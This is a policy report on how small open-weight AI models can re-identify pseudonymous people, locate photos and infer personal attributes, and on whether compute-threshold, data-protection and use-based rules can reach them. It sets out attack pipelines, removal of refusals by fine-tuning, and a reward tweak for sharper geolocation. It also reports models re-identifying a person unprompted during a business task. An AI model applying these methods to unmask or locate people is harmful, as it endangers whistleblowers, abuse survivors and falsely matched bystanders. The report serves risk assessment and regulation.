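# Regulating re-identification, geolocation and profiling by small open-weight AI models

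## The harms, the models and the kinds of rule

Re-identification, geolocation and profiling are ways of learning something about a person that the person has not disclosed. Private investigators, advertisers and stalkers have long done this by hand. General-purpose AI models can now do much of the work, and some are free to download and small enough to run on a home computer. But governments have aimed their new rules for general-purpose AI mainly at the largest models, because they expect the most serious dangers to appear there first.

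Re-identification means linking pseudonymous or anonymised data to a named person, or to another account held by the same person. For example, a nurse might complain about her hospital under an invented username, and her manager might identify her from passing remarks about her shifts, her town and her two children.

Geolocation means using the visible content of a photo to work out where it was taken, without the location metadata that phones attach. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a social-media fad of April 2025 in which people uploaded pictures of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which named the place quickly and often correctly.

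Profiling means inferring personal attributes such as age, income, health or politics from someone's text, images or behaviour. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a nasty intersection on his way to work, where he always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment mentions no city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

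In practice, these activities support one another. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) treats re-identification as profiling followed by matching. An attacker builds a description of the anonymous person, then searches among known people for someone who fits it. A place recognised in a photo adds a detail to that description. The harms can still occur separately, so anyone drafting a rule has to decide which to cover. An insurer can treat a customer worse because of an inferred illness without unmasking any account, and a whistleblower can lose her job even if only her name is revealed.

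### Inference is not memorisation

A language model can reveal personal facts by repeating its training data. For example, it may reproduce a phone number that appeared on enough web pages. This is called memorisation, and it differs from inference capability, which is the ability to derive facts about a person that the input does not state. GPT-4 could locate the Melbourne commuter from general information about where drivers make hook turns, so it did not need training data about that person.

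Staab and colleagues argue that memorisation threatens only people whose data went into training, whereas inference works on any text that someone gives the model. They also checked whether memorisation could explain their results on Reddit profiles, and found no memorised material beyond a few common web addresses and quotations.

Deleting a person's data, a natural remedy for a privacy complaint against an AI developer, does not stop a model from inferring facts about that person from text a user supplies. If a developer removes all of a woman's data from its training set and trains the model afresh, the new model cannot recite her old posts, but a stranger can still paste them in and ask where she lives and what she earns. To prevent that by editing the training data, the developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of traffic rules, dialects, salaries and school calendars, which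 is much of what makes the model useful.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on text from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, so some recall may have helped in their experiments. Giving the models more reasoning effort improved the results substantially, which memory alone would not explain. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot fully separate recall from reasoning.

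Researchers have studied memorisation far more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% were about leakage of training data and 5.8% were about inference of personal attributes. Policymakers therefore have many tools against memorisation and far fewer against inference.

### How few facts single a person out

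Computer scientists showed long before language models that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census counts of people in each age group in each US postcode to estimate that postcode, sex and full date of birth were likely to be unique for 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%. The share was 53% with town instead of postcode, and 18% with county.

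Cambridge, Massachusetts, had five postcodes. With two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years, that gives 365,000 possible combinations of postcode, sex and date of birth for 54,805 registered voters, so most combinations belong to one person or to nobody. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list, with names and addresses, for twenty dollars. Hospital records in circulation at the time often carried the same three facts without the names, so matching the two lists on those facts could show whose records they were. Her earliest case, according to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

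The 87% figure is probably too high. Golle repeated the analysis on 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, which is safer to quote and still a majority of the population.

Unlike birth dates and postcodes, film ratings do not look like identifying information. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm scores every record by how closely it fits the few ratings and dates the attacker knows, giving extra weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score is well above the second-highest, and otherwise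 reports no match.

Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. This was possible because the data were sparse, and most subscribers' records did not closely resemble any other record in the dataset.

There was much less evidence for naming a record's owner than for singling out the record. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two strong matches, which they called a proof of concept. One match exposed private ratings that appeared to reveal the user's politics.

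Netflix had argued that releasing only a sample of its records helped protect subscribers. To test this, the two researchers deleted a target's record and searched again, and the algorithm usually reported correctly that the person was absent. An attacker can therefore tell a real match from a chance resemblance. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about incomplete datasets in general.

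People's movements can be as distinctive as their tastes. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with roughly the tenth root of the resolution. Having more people in the dataset also helps little. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million.

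### Practical obscurity

Lermen and colleagues explain why pseudonymous accounts survived for so long even though so little information is enough to identify someone. The older attacks needed structured data, such as a table with a column for postcodes or ratings. Forum posts are unstructured, so someone had to read them, note the clues and follow them up, and few targets were worth the hours.

American law calls this sort of protection "practical obscurity", meaning that the facts are not secret, but finding and assembling them takes more effort than most people will make. The term comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, where the government used it for what Charles Medico stood to lose if the FBI released his criminal record. A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had requested the record of Medico, whose family's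 company had alleged links to organised crime. They argued that his privacy interest was close to zero because each arrest or conviction was already a public event. The court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have ended this protection for pseudonymous accounts, mainly by reducing the effort needed to follow clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed. If they are right, the loss is awkward for lawmakers, because much of the protection was never in a statute. Few legislatures saw a need to stop people from reading ten years of a stranger's public posts and drawing conclusions from them, since hardly anyone would do it.

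### Open weights and one graphics card

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers who keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet can log those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models are less open than traditional open-source software, because developers often withhold the training data and code. Releasing the weights still removes the developer's control, since nobody can recall the copies and licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce. Users can also remove built-in refusals cheaply through fine-tuning, which is further training on a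 smaller set of examples.

Which models a private person can run depends mostly on memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, according to a conference talk write-up by AI Engineer (2026). Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values, which take fewer bits to store. At four bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 20 gigabytes, leaving room on the card for the text being processed. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, usually only a little at four bits and more below that.

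In this report, a small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which in 2026 means roughly 40 billion parameters or fewer. The largest open-weight models are too large for such a card. Mireshghallah and Li report that current smartphones run models of 7 billion parameters acceptably.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the most capable ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The benchmarks Epoch used cover science questions, general knowledge and user preference, but do not measure how well a model identifies the person behind an anonymous account or works out where a photo was taken.

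### Training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models need a way to measure them, and the usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For most language models a simple estimate is good enough:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

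A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Quantising the model afterwards reduces its size in memory but doesn't change its training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the estimate for the smaller model doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one.

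### Three kinds of rule

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents. Thresholds are convenient because a developer knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so it can tell whether the law will apply. A regulator can also check the calculation without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. However, the threshold is only a stand-in for capability. Özcan and colleagues accept size as an imperfect proxy, and they want policymakers to treat advanced open-weight models separately from the rest. They worry most about models helping people create new pathogens or carry out automated cyberattacks.

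Data-protection law applies according to the kind of information being processed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and Staab and colleagues note that this definition includes every attribute they had models infer, such as location and income. Whoever decides why and how to process the data has the main duties, and must have a legal basis for the processing and respect the rights of the people concerned. The same rules apply whether they use a frontier model, a small one or a spreadsheet.

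A use-based rule prohibits conduct. Stalking laws are an old example, and a newer one is the EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. These rules apply to models of any size and do not depend on the developer's cooperation. But someone has to discover the violation, and no one receives a report when a person misuses a model on a home computer.

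Experts have focused on the largest models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers privacy, which the 2025 edition did, and leaves such broader concerns to other assessments. This narrower scope is reasonable if the danger comes from frontier models, but the model used to unmask an account or locate a photo may be one that a hobbyist downloaded last year. Whether a regime built for the largest models can address harms from small ones depends partly on how well small models perform these tasks, and partly on their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with other tools. It also depends on whether rules about data and conduct can reach a person working alone with a graphics card.

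## Testing how well small models profile and re-identify people from text

Testing whether a model can re-identify people requires knowing who they are. Only the owner of a truly pseudonymous account knows whose it is, and a researcher who works it out has already re-identified that person. Most tests therefore use people whose identity is public and hide it from the model.

### Getting an answer key without unmasking anyone

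In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification in two ways. First, they collected Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed the owners' names, web addresses, social-media handles and anything else that directly identified them, but left in employers, cities, hobbies and colleagues' names. Second, they split a single Reddit user's history into two separate accounts and checked whether their method could match them.

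Both designs make the attacker's job easier than usual. Someone who links a forum account to a CV is not hiding their identity, and probably writes more freely about work than a whistleblower would. The two halves of a Reddit history come from one person on one site, whereas someone with a secret second account may avoid discussing the same subjects on both. When Lermen and colleagues split histories by date, they discarded everything written within a one-year window around the cut, so that the halves could not match merely because they discussed the same events.

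They accept that their tests may overstate how many ordinary users an attacker would find, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for real accounts, because a careful attacker would not guess wrongly more often about an average profile. This is only partly convincing, because in most of their tests every target had a match among the candidates. Many real targets have no match, so any guess about them is wrong.

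*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built its answer key by having a model write 822 synthetic interviews around facts about real people. All of them had introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives. Human judges could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones. But everyone in the set has a public web presence, so the results provide little evidence about people who don't.

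In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. One member of the team had co-chaired the conference programme and knew who wrote each review. He ran those experiments alone so that his colleagues never saw the texts. This is the most realistic answer key of the four, because the reviewers expected anonymity and nobody had published who wrote which review, but few researchers have access to anything like it.

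### What Lermen and colleagues found

The method has four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the extract stage, a language model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile of their work, location, interests and habits. In the search stage, another kind of model turns each profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar profiles get similar numbers, so a computer can quickly find the candidates closest to the target. In the reason stage, a stronger model reads the shortlist, picks the most likely candidate or none, and checks the choice. In the calibrate stage, the attacker gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a cut-off.

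A stricter cut-off raises precision, the share of guesses that are right, but lowers recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed precision. At 99% precision, one guess in a hundred is wrong.

In the main test, the attacker knows a person's LinkedIn profile and tries to find their pseudonymous Hacker News account among about 89,000 candidates. The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles. The classical method in the table adapts the algorithm that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings, applying it to 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

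| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, reasoning increased the number of people found tenfold. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at that precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but made no difference at 90% precision. The 45.1% is best read as the top of a range, because Lermen and colleagues report in their analysis of pool size a recall of 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision.

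Recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, search and reasoning together found 82% of targets among 100 candidates, 68% among 1,000 and 55% among 89,000. On average, recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% among a million candidates, although nobody has tested a pool of that size.

The small pools matter more for many of the people a rule would protect. A hospital manager who wants to know which of a hundred nurses wrote a complaint doesn't have to search the whole internet. In a pool of that size, search alone found 74% of targets, only eight percentage points fewer than search with reasoning. The reasoning stage, which gains most from a powerful model, is therefore least important to an attacker who already has a list of suspects.

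People who have written more are also much easier to re-identify. In one Reddit test, the attacker had to match users' posts in the largest film forum with their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. When Lermen and colleagues used whole comment histories split by date, with 10,000 candidates, they identified 67.3% of users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The classical method identified less than 1% at either level.

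They also gave anonymised profiles, without any list of candidates, to an agent, meaning a model that can search the web, read the results and decide what to look up next. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) and wrongly named 25, a precision of 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The agent named only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had posted on a forum about software careers, probably because their comments were more generic.

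### The Anthropic interviews

One group of targets had expected some privacy. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Tianshi Li, 2026) showed that a model with web search could match some of the scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues report that Li tried 24 interviews and identified six people. Their own agent tried 33 and identified nine, along with two whose public profiles contradicted the transcripts. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identified six using a Google model, possibly including some of the same people. All three teams had to check the matches by hand because the dataset didn't include the participants' identities.

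These teams concentrated on scientists, who leave a trail of publications, and the rate is much lower across the whole collection. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) applied the earlier method to all 1,250 interviews and could verify 53 identifications, or 4.2%. Wen and Li verified 43 in a separate run. The true number may be higher, because some correct guesses can't be confirmed. Still, a starting estimate of the risk to a typical interviewee should be nearer 4% than 67%.

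Re-identification can also happen when nobody asks for it. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Only one person appeared in both. They then asked an ordinary business question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in at most 25%. A rule that applies only to people who intend to identify someone would miss these cases.

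### Which stages a small model could do

Lermen and colleagues used closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They point out that refusals and monitoring by these companies may do little to stop such attacks, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising or ranking.

Some open-weight models already identify people from text as well as closed ones do. Wen and Li tested fifteen model set-ups on their synthetic interviews. The best five identified between 47% and 48% of people, and two of those five used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. But Wen and Li compared open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones. Whether one graphics card would be enough has to be judged separately for each stage.

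The extract stage has the most evidence because it amounts to profiling. Staab and colleagues began this research in 2023 with Reddit profiles, and later teams have reused their scoring rules and synthetic data. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating agents. Its developers reported that it inferred attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

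*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison by model size. It tested eleven models on inferring up to fifteen kinds of personal information, such as age, nationality and occupation, about everyone mentioned in 144 European court judgments and 151 short synthetic online texts. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models. The last five are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

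| Model | Parameters | Court judgments | Online texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 67% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 68% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 61% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 51% | 56% |

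Gemma-3-27B was about four-fifths as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more accurate than a model over twice its size. However, two features of the test make the small models look better than they are. The scores count only the people each model detected, and Gemma-3-4B missed more than 30% of the people in the text. Most of the facts were also easy to infer, and some, such as names, were stated in the text. Accuracy fell on the harder items, which are closer to what an attacker would need to infer about a cautious writer.

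Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested ten open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic conversations created by Staab and colleagues. Within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, the larger model was more accurate. Across families, size was a poor guide to accuracy. Llama-2-13B did worse than several smaller models, and Gemma-4-12B beat Qwen3-14B. The Gemma result is less reliable because Gemma-4-12B also graded the free-text answers, including its own. The Qwen3 models' lead over Llama 2 is more credible and may be partly due to training data, since their developer used 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

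Fine-tuning can improve a small model at a task closely related to re-identification. Wen and Li trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a few hundred interviews to mark the passages that helped identify people. Their standard was the set of passages chosen by a closed model that had seen the attackers' searches. Before training, 20% of the text the small model marked matched those choices, and afterwards 77% did. Wen and Li wanted a tool for redaction, but an attacker extracting clues has to find the same passages.

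The search stage probably doesn't need a large model. The classical algorithms run on any computer and still work very well when the data are already in a table. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 records. Given eight imprecise ratings, the classical algorithm identified 98% of users and GPT-5 identified 99%. GPT-5 had a clear advantage only when given just two ratings, identifying 79% of users compared with 56% for the classical algorithm.

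*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) compared ways of linking anonymous chatbot conversations to known users. On one of its two datasets, counting short sequences of characters worked as well as Google's closed embeddings when the attacker tolerated few false alarms. The closed embeddings were better on the other dataset.

Searching the open web is harder. In the AgentDoxx tests, once the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91% of the time, and even the weakest did so 80% of the time. But the best set-up got the name into the results for only 53% of interviews. A small model's main difficulty may therefore be deciding what to look up.

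Reasoning is the most uncertain stage. The nearest test is in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), which tested how well Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, could restore masked details in 127 court judgments. The model restored between 5% and 8% of direct identifiers, such as names, when it could consult general background documents, and up to 81.5% when those documents also included the original judgments.

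The higher figure mainly shows that a small model can copy a name from a document that contains it. Someone linking two accounts has no such document and must decide whether two sets of remarks come from the same person. A version of the model trained to reason did better, but mostly when the original judgments were available, and it took about 25 times as long.

Calibration varies from model to model. When Wen and Li kept only the guesses labelled high-confidence by the model, six set-ups were right at least 89% of the time, three of them with open-weight models. Without web search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash remained reliable, but the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's most confident guesses that were correct fell from 99% to 55%. Desai and colleagues found the same overconfidence in its successor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also tested without search. About 5% of its answers were wrong despite a stated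 confidence of 80% or more, compared with 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An attacker using an overconfident model has to check its guesses by hand or accept many more errors.

### Recognising an author from memory

Desai and colleagues tested a method that skips most of these stages. They gave a model one text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the confidential peer reviews. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those whose author had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year.

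The models combined inference with knowledge from training. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. But the models did much better with authors whose other writing they had probably seen in training. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it had rated as very familiar and none of those by people it had rated as unknown.

Small models are probably furthest behind here, because they have fewer parameters in which to store knowledge about individual writers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in this part of the study, named 5.4% of the reviewers. That is not necessarily a ceiling for small models. On the separate task of telling human prose from AI prose, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 27B was 78% accurate, compared with 71% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

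### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have carried out every stage of account linking using only models chosen to fit on one consumer graphics card. Evidence on the separate stages suggests that such models can extract useful profiles and search through them, and that they would be most dangerous when the list of suspects is short. It is unknown whether they can pick one account out of tens of thousands with few errors.

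A regulator could measure fairly cheaply how well small models re-identify people by repeating the split-history test with a small model in place of the closed one at each stage and reporting recall at 99% precision. The test should include many people who have no match, because the reliability of the results depends on them.

### False matches

Suppose an attacker's method finds 45% of the people who have a match, and wrongly names someone for 0.5% of the people who have none. The second rate is illustrative. If π is the share of targets who have a match, then:

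precision = (π × 0.45) / (π × 0.45 + (1 − π) × 0.005)

If an attacker has 10,000 targets and one in ten has a match, the attacker correctly identifies 450 of the 1,000 people with a match and wrongly names someone for 45 of the other 9,000. Precision is 450 out of 495, or about 91%. If only one in a hundred has a match, the attacker using the same method correctly identifies 45 people and wrongly names someone about 50 times, so precision falls to about 48% and more than half of the identifications are wrong.

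Whether the list of candidates includes the author depends on the attacker. A manager who knows that a complaint came from someone on the ward has a list that almost certainly includes the author. But if a company tries to match every commenter on a political forum to its customer database, most of the commenters will never have been customers.

Lermen and colleagues analysed this problem with a fuller version of the formula, which also counts wrong guesses about people who do have a match. They added 5,000 Reddit users with no match to their test and calculated what would happen as people with a match became rarer. An attacker can respond with a stricter cut-off, which restores precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues concluded that, at 90% precision, their method would still find at least 9% of the people with a match, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

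The test was too small to establish 90% precision at 9% recall when only one person in 10,000 has a match. That precision allows only about one false match per million people without a match. The test included 5,000 such people, so the result depends on none of them having been falsely matched at that cut-off. Finding no false matches among 5,000 people is consistent with an actual false-match rate of 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. If one target in ten had a match, precision at the same error rate would be about 94%. The method may therefore be reliable for a well-chosen group of targets, but it is unproven for searching a whole platform.

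When a method that looks for similar profiles names the wrong person, it will be someone who resembles the target, such as a colleague in the same hospital or a researcher in the same small field. That person may never learn why an employer stopped trusting them or a stranger started sending threats. If they do find out, they have to prove that they don't own the account, which is difficult when the real owner has good reason to stay silent.

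Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, 82% of the answers named a specific, unrelated individual.

Poor accuracy protects people only from attackers who care whether a match is correct. An employer considering a dismissal may check a match before acting on it, but a harasser may not, and a fraudster who sends thousands of personalised messages loses little when half reach the wrong person. Small models that make more mistakes could therefore cause fewer successful re-identifications and more false accusations. A law that prohibits only successful re-identification would give the falsely accused no remedy.

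## Testing how well small models locate and identify people from images

People who are careful about what they write may still post photos that show where they live or who they are. Geolocation is easier to test than re-identification from text, because many public photos include coordinates. Researchers remove the coordinates, ask a model where the photographer stood, and measure the error without identifying anyone. But the scores depend heavily on how large an error the test allows and which photos it uses.

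### Scoring a guess

Some tests ask for place names and report country, region and city accuracy, meaning the share of photos for which the model names the right one. Others ask for coordinates and calculate the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location:

d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

Here φ is latitude and λ is longitude, both in radians, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Researchers then report the share of guesses that fall within set distances of the true location, usually 1 km (street), 25 km (city) and 200 km (region).

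A circle with a radius of 25 km covers about 1,960 square kilometres, more than Greater London, while one with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1. At 5,000 residents per square kilometre, the smaller circle still contains some 15,700 people, so the label "street" overstates the precision. But a stalker can search an area that small on foot, or compare the photo with street-level imagery online. Knowing the right city does little to help someone find a particular home, although it may be enough to endanger a person who has secretly moved away from a violent partner.

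Papers also define labels such as "city-level" differently. *VeilLens* (2026), which tests ways of protecting photos, sets the city threshold at 10 km and counts any guess within that distance as a privacy failure. A claim of "city-level accuracy" therefore means little unless it states the distance used.

### GeoVista

In *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model to work much as a human investigator does. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with 7 billion parameters, and gave it tools to magnify part of the image and search the web. The model works as an agent, with up to six rounds per image in training.

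The team trained the small model in two stages. First, they had a stronger closed model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-vision, pick out parts of each photo worth magnifying, write search queries and reason towards an answer. They then fine-tuned the small model on the roughly 2,000 worked examples this produced. They kept examples with wrong answers because the purpose was to teach the routine.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on 12,000 images. The model guessed the location of each image several times, and training made guesses that scored above the group's average more likely. A guess earned 4 points for the right city, 2 for only the right state or province, 1 for only the right country and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model's four guesses for a photo of Los Angeles are Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Toronto. They earn 4, 2, 1 and 0 points, an average of 1.75, so training makes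 the first two guesses more likely and the others less likely.

GeoVista's reward does not measure accuracy below the city level. If all four attempts at a photo name Los Angeles, they earn the same score and the model learns nothing from that photo, even if one attempt found the street. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that falls steadily with distance from the true location, so answers in the same city can earn different scores. Adopting such a reward would be an obvious change to try for anyone who wanted a version of GeoVista that was better at finding streets.

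The team tested GeoVista on GeoBench, their own set of 1,142 images from around the world. GeoBench contains 512 ordinary photos, 512 street panoramas and a smaller number of satellite images. They left out famous landmarks, which are too easy to locate, and images with almost no clues, such as plain rooms and close-ups of food.

| Model | Right city, all images | Right city, ordinary photos | Within 3 km | Median error |
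|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% | 0.80 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 73.8% | 58.1% | 1.67 km |
| GeoVista | 72.7% | 72.3% | 52.8% | 2.35 km |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 67.9% | 55.1% | 1.86 km |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 32.6% | 44.7% | 29.3% | 2,210 km |

GeoVista named the right city more often than GPT-5 and almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did worse on distance than every closed model tested, though not much worse than GPT-5. The GeoVista paper does not report how often the model came within 1 km, the distance that matters most to a stalker. It measures distance by converting the place named in each answer into coordinates, so an answer that names only a city can count as within 3 km if the photographer was near the city's centre.

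A single summary figure can mislead about the untuned model's accuracy. The model came within 3 km for 29% of images, but its median error was over 2,000 km. An attacker could not always tell whether a given guess was in the right neighbourhood or the wrong part of the world.

Both stages of training were necessary. The median error was 55 km with reinforcement learning alone and 11 km with the worked examples alone. Tools alone were not enough, since three other open models of the same size had the same tools and none named the right city for more than 31% of images. Accuracy on panoramas rose by a nearly constant amount each time the team doubled the number of reinforcement learning images, from 1,500 to 12,000, so a larger set would probably have helped further.

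For a regulator, how GeoVista was trained matters more than how it ranked. The base model was free to download, the strong model supplied only 2,000 examples, and the additional training used far too little compute to reach any legal threshold. But GeoVista sends its web searches to an outside company, so even someone using it at home leaves a trace with that company.

### Comparisons with larger models

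Small models do much worse without this kind of training. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with the same instructions on four sets of photos, and closed models did best on all four. On a set chosen to resemble social-media posts, GPT-4.1 located 61% of photos to within 1 km. The Qwen-2.5 models located 9% with 7 billion parameters, 31% with 32 billion and 36% with 72 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model fits on a consumer graphics card after quantisation, and it scored only 5 percentage points below the 72-billion-parameter one.

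Nearly all the models did best on the social-media-like photos. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 61% on those photos to 19% on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It came even within 100 km of the right location on only 12% of street views from around the world. About 85% of the social-media-like photos contained text, such as a shop sign, which probably explains much of the difference. This pattern is bad for privacy because the models are most accurate on the sort of photo that people share.

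Some of the low scores are misleading because the models failed to answer, and a regulator who treated these failures to answer as inability would underestimate the risk. Two Gemma-3 models located none of the social-media-like photos to within 1 km because they consistently failed to give a direct location. Yet *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B named the right city for 37.6% of the photos in its own test. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give coordinates for 61% of photos on average, largely because it refused. Refusals offer some protection when a company controls the model, but users can remove them from an open-weight model.

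*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gap between open and closed models. Its EarthWhere benchmark combines country questions with harder street-level tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.3% overall, compared with 34.7% for the best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, which is too large for one consumer graphics card. The other open-weight models averaged 19.6% on the country questions, worse than random guessing among the four options. One possible reason is that the team had used open-weight models to filter out easy images, leaving those that such models tend to get wrong.

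EarthWhere also shows how much accuracy can vary by region. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km for 65.6% of the images taken from YouTube videos, which mostly show Europe and America, but for only 6.4% of those from the Chinese site Bilibili. The team attributes the gap to regional bias in the models, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Web search is useful only when the image contains something worth looking up. It helped on the street-level tasks but not on the country questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.2 percentage points with search on.

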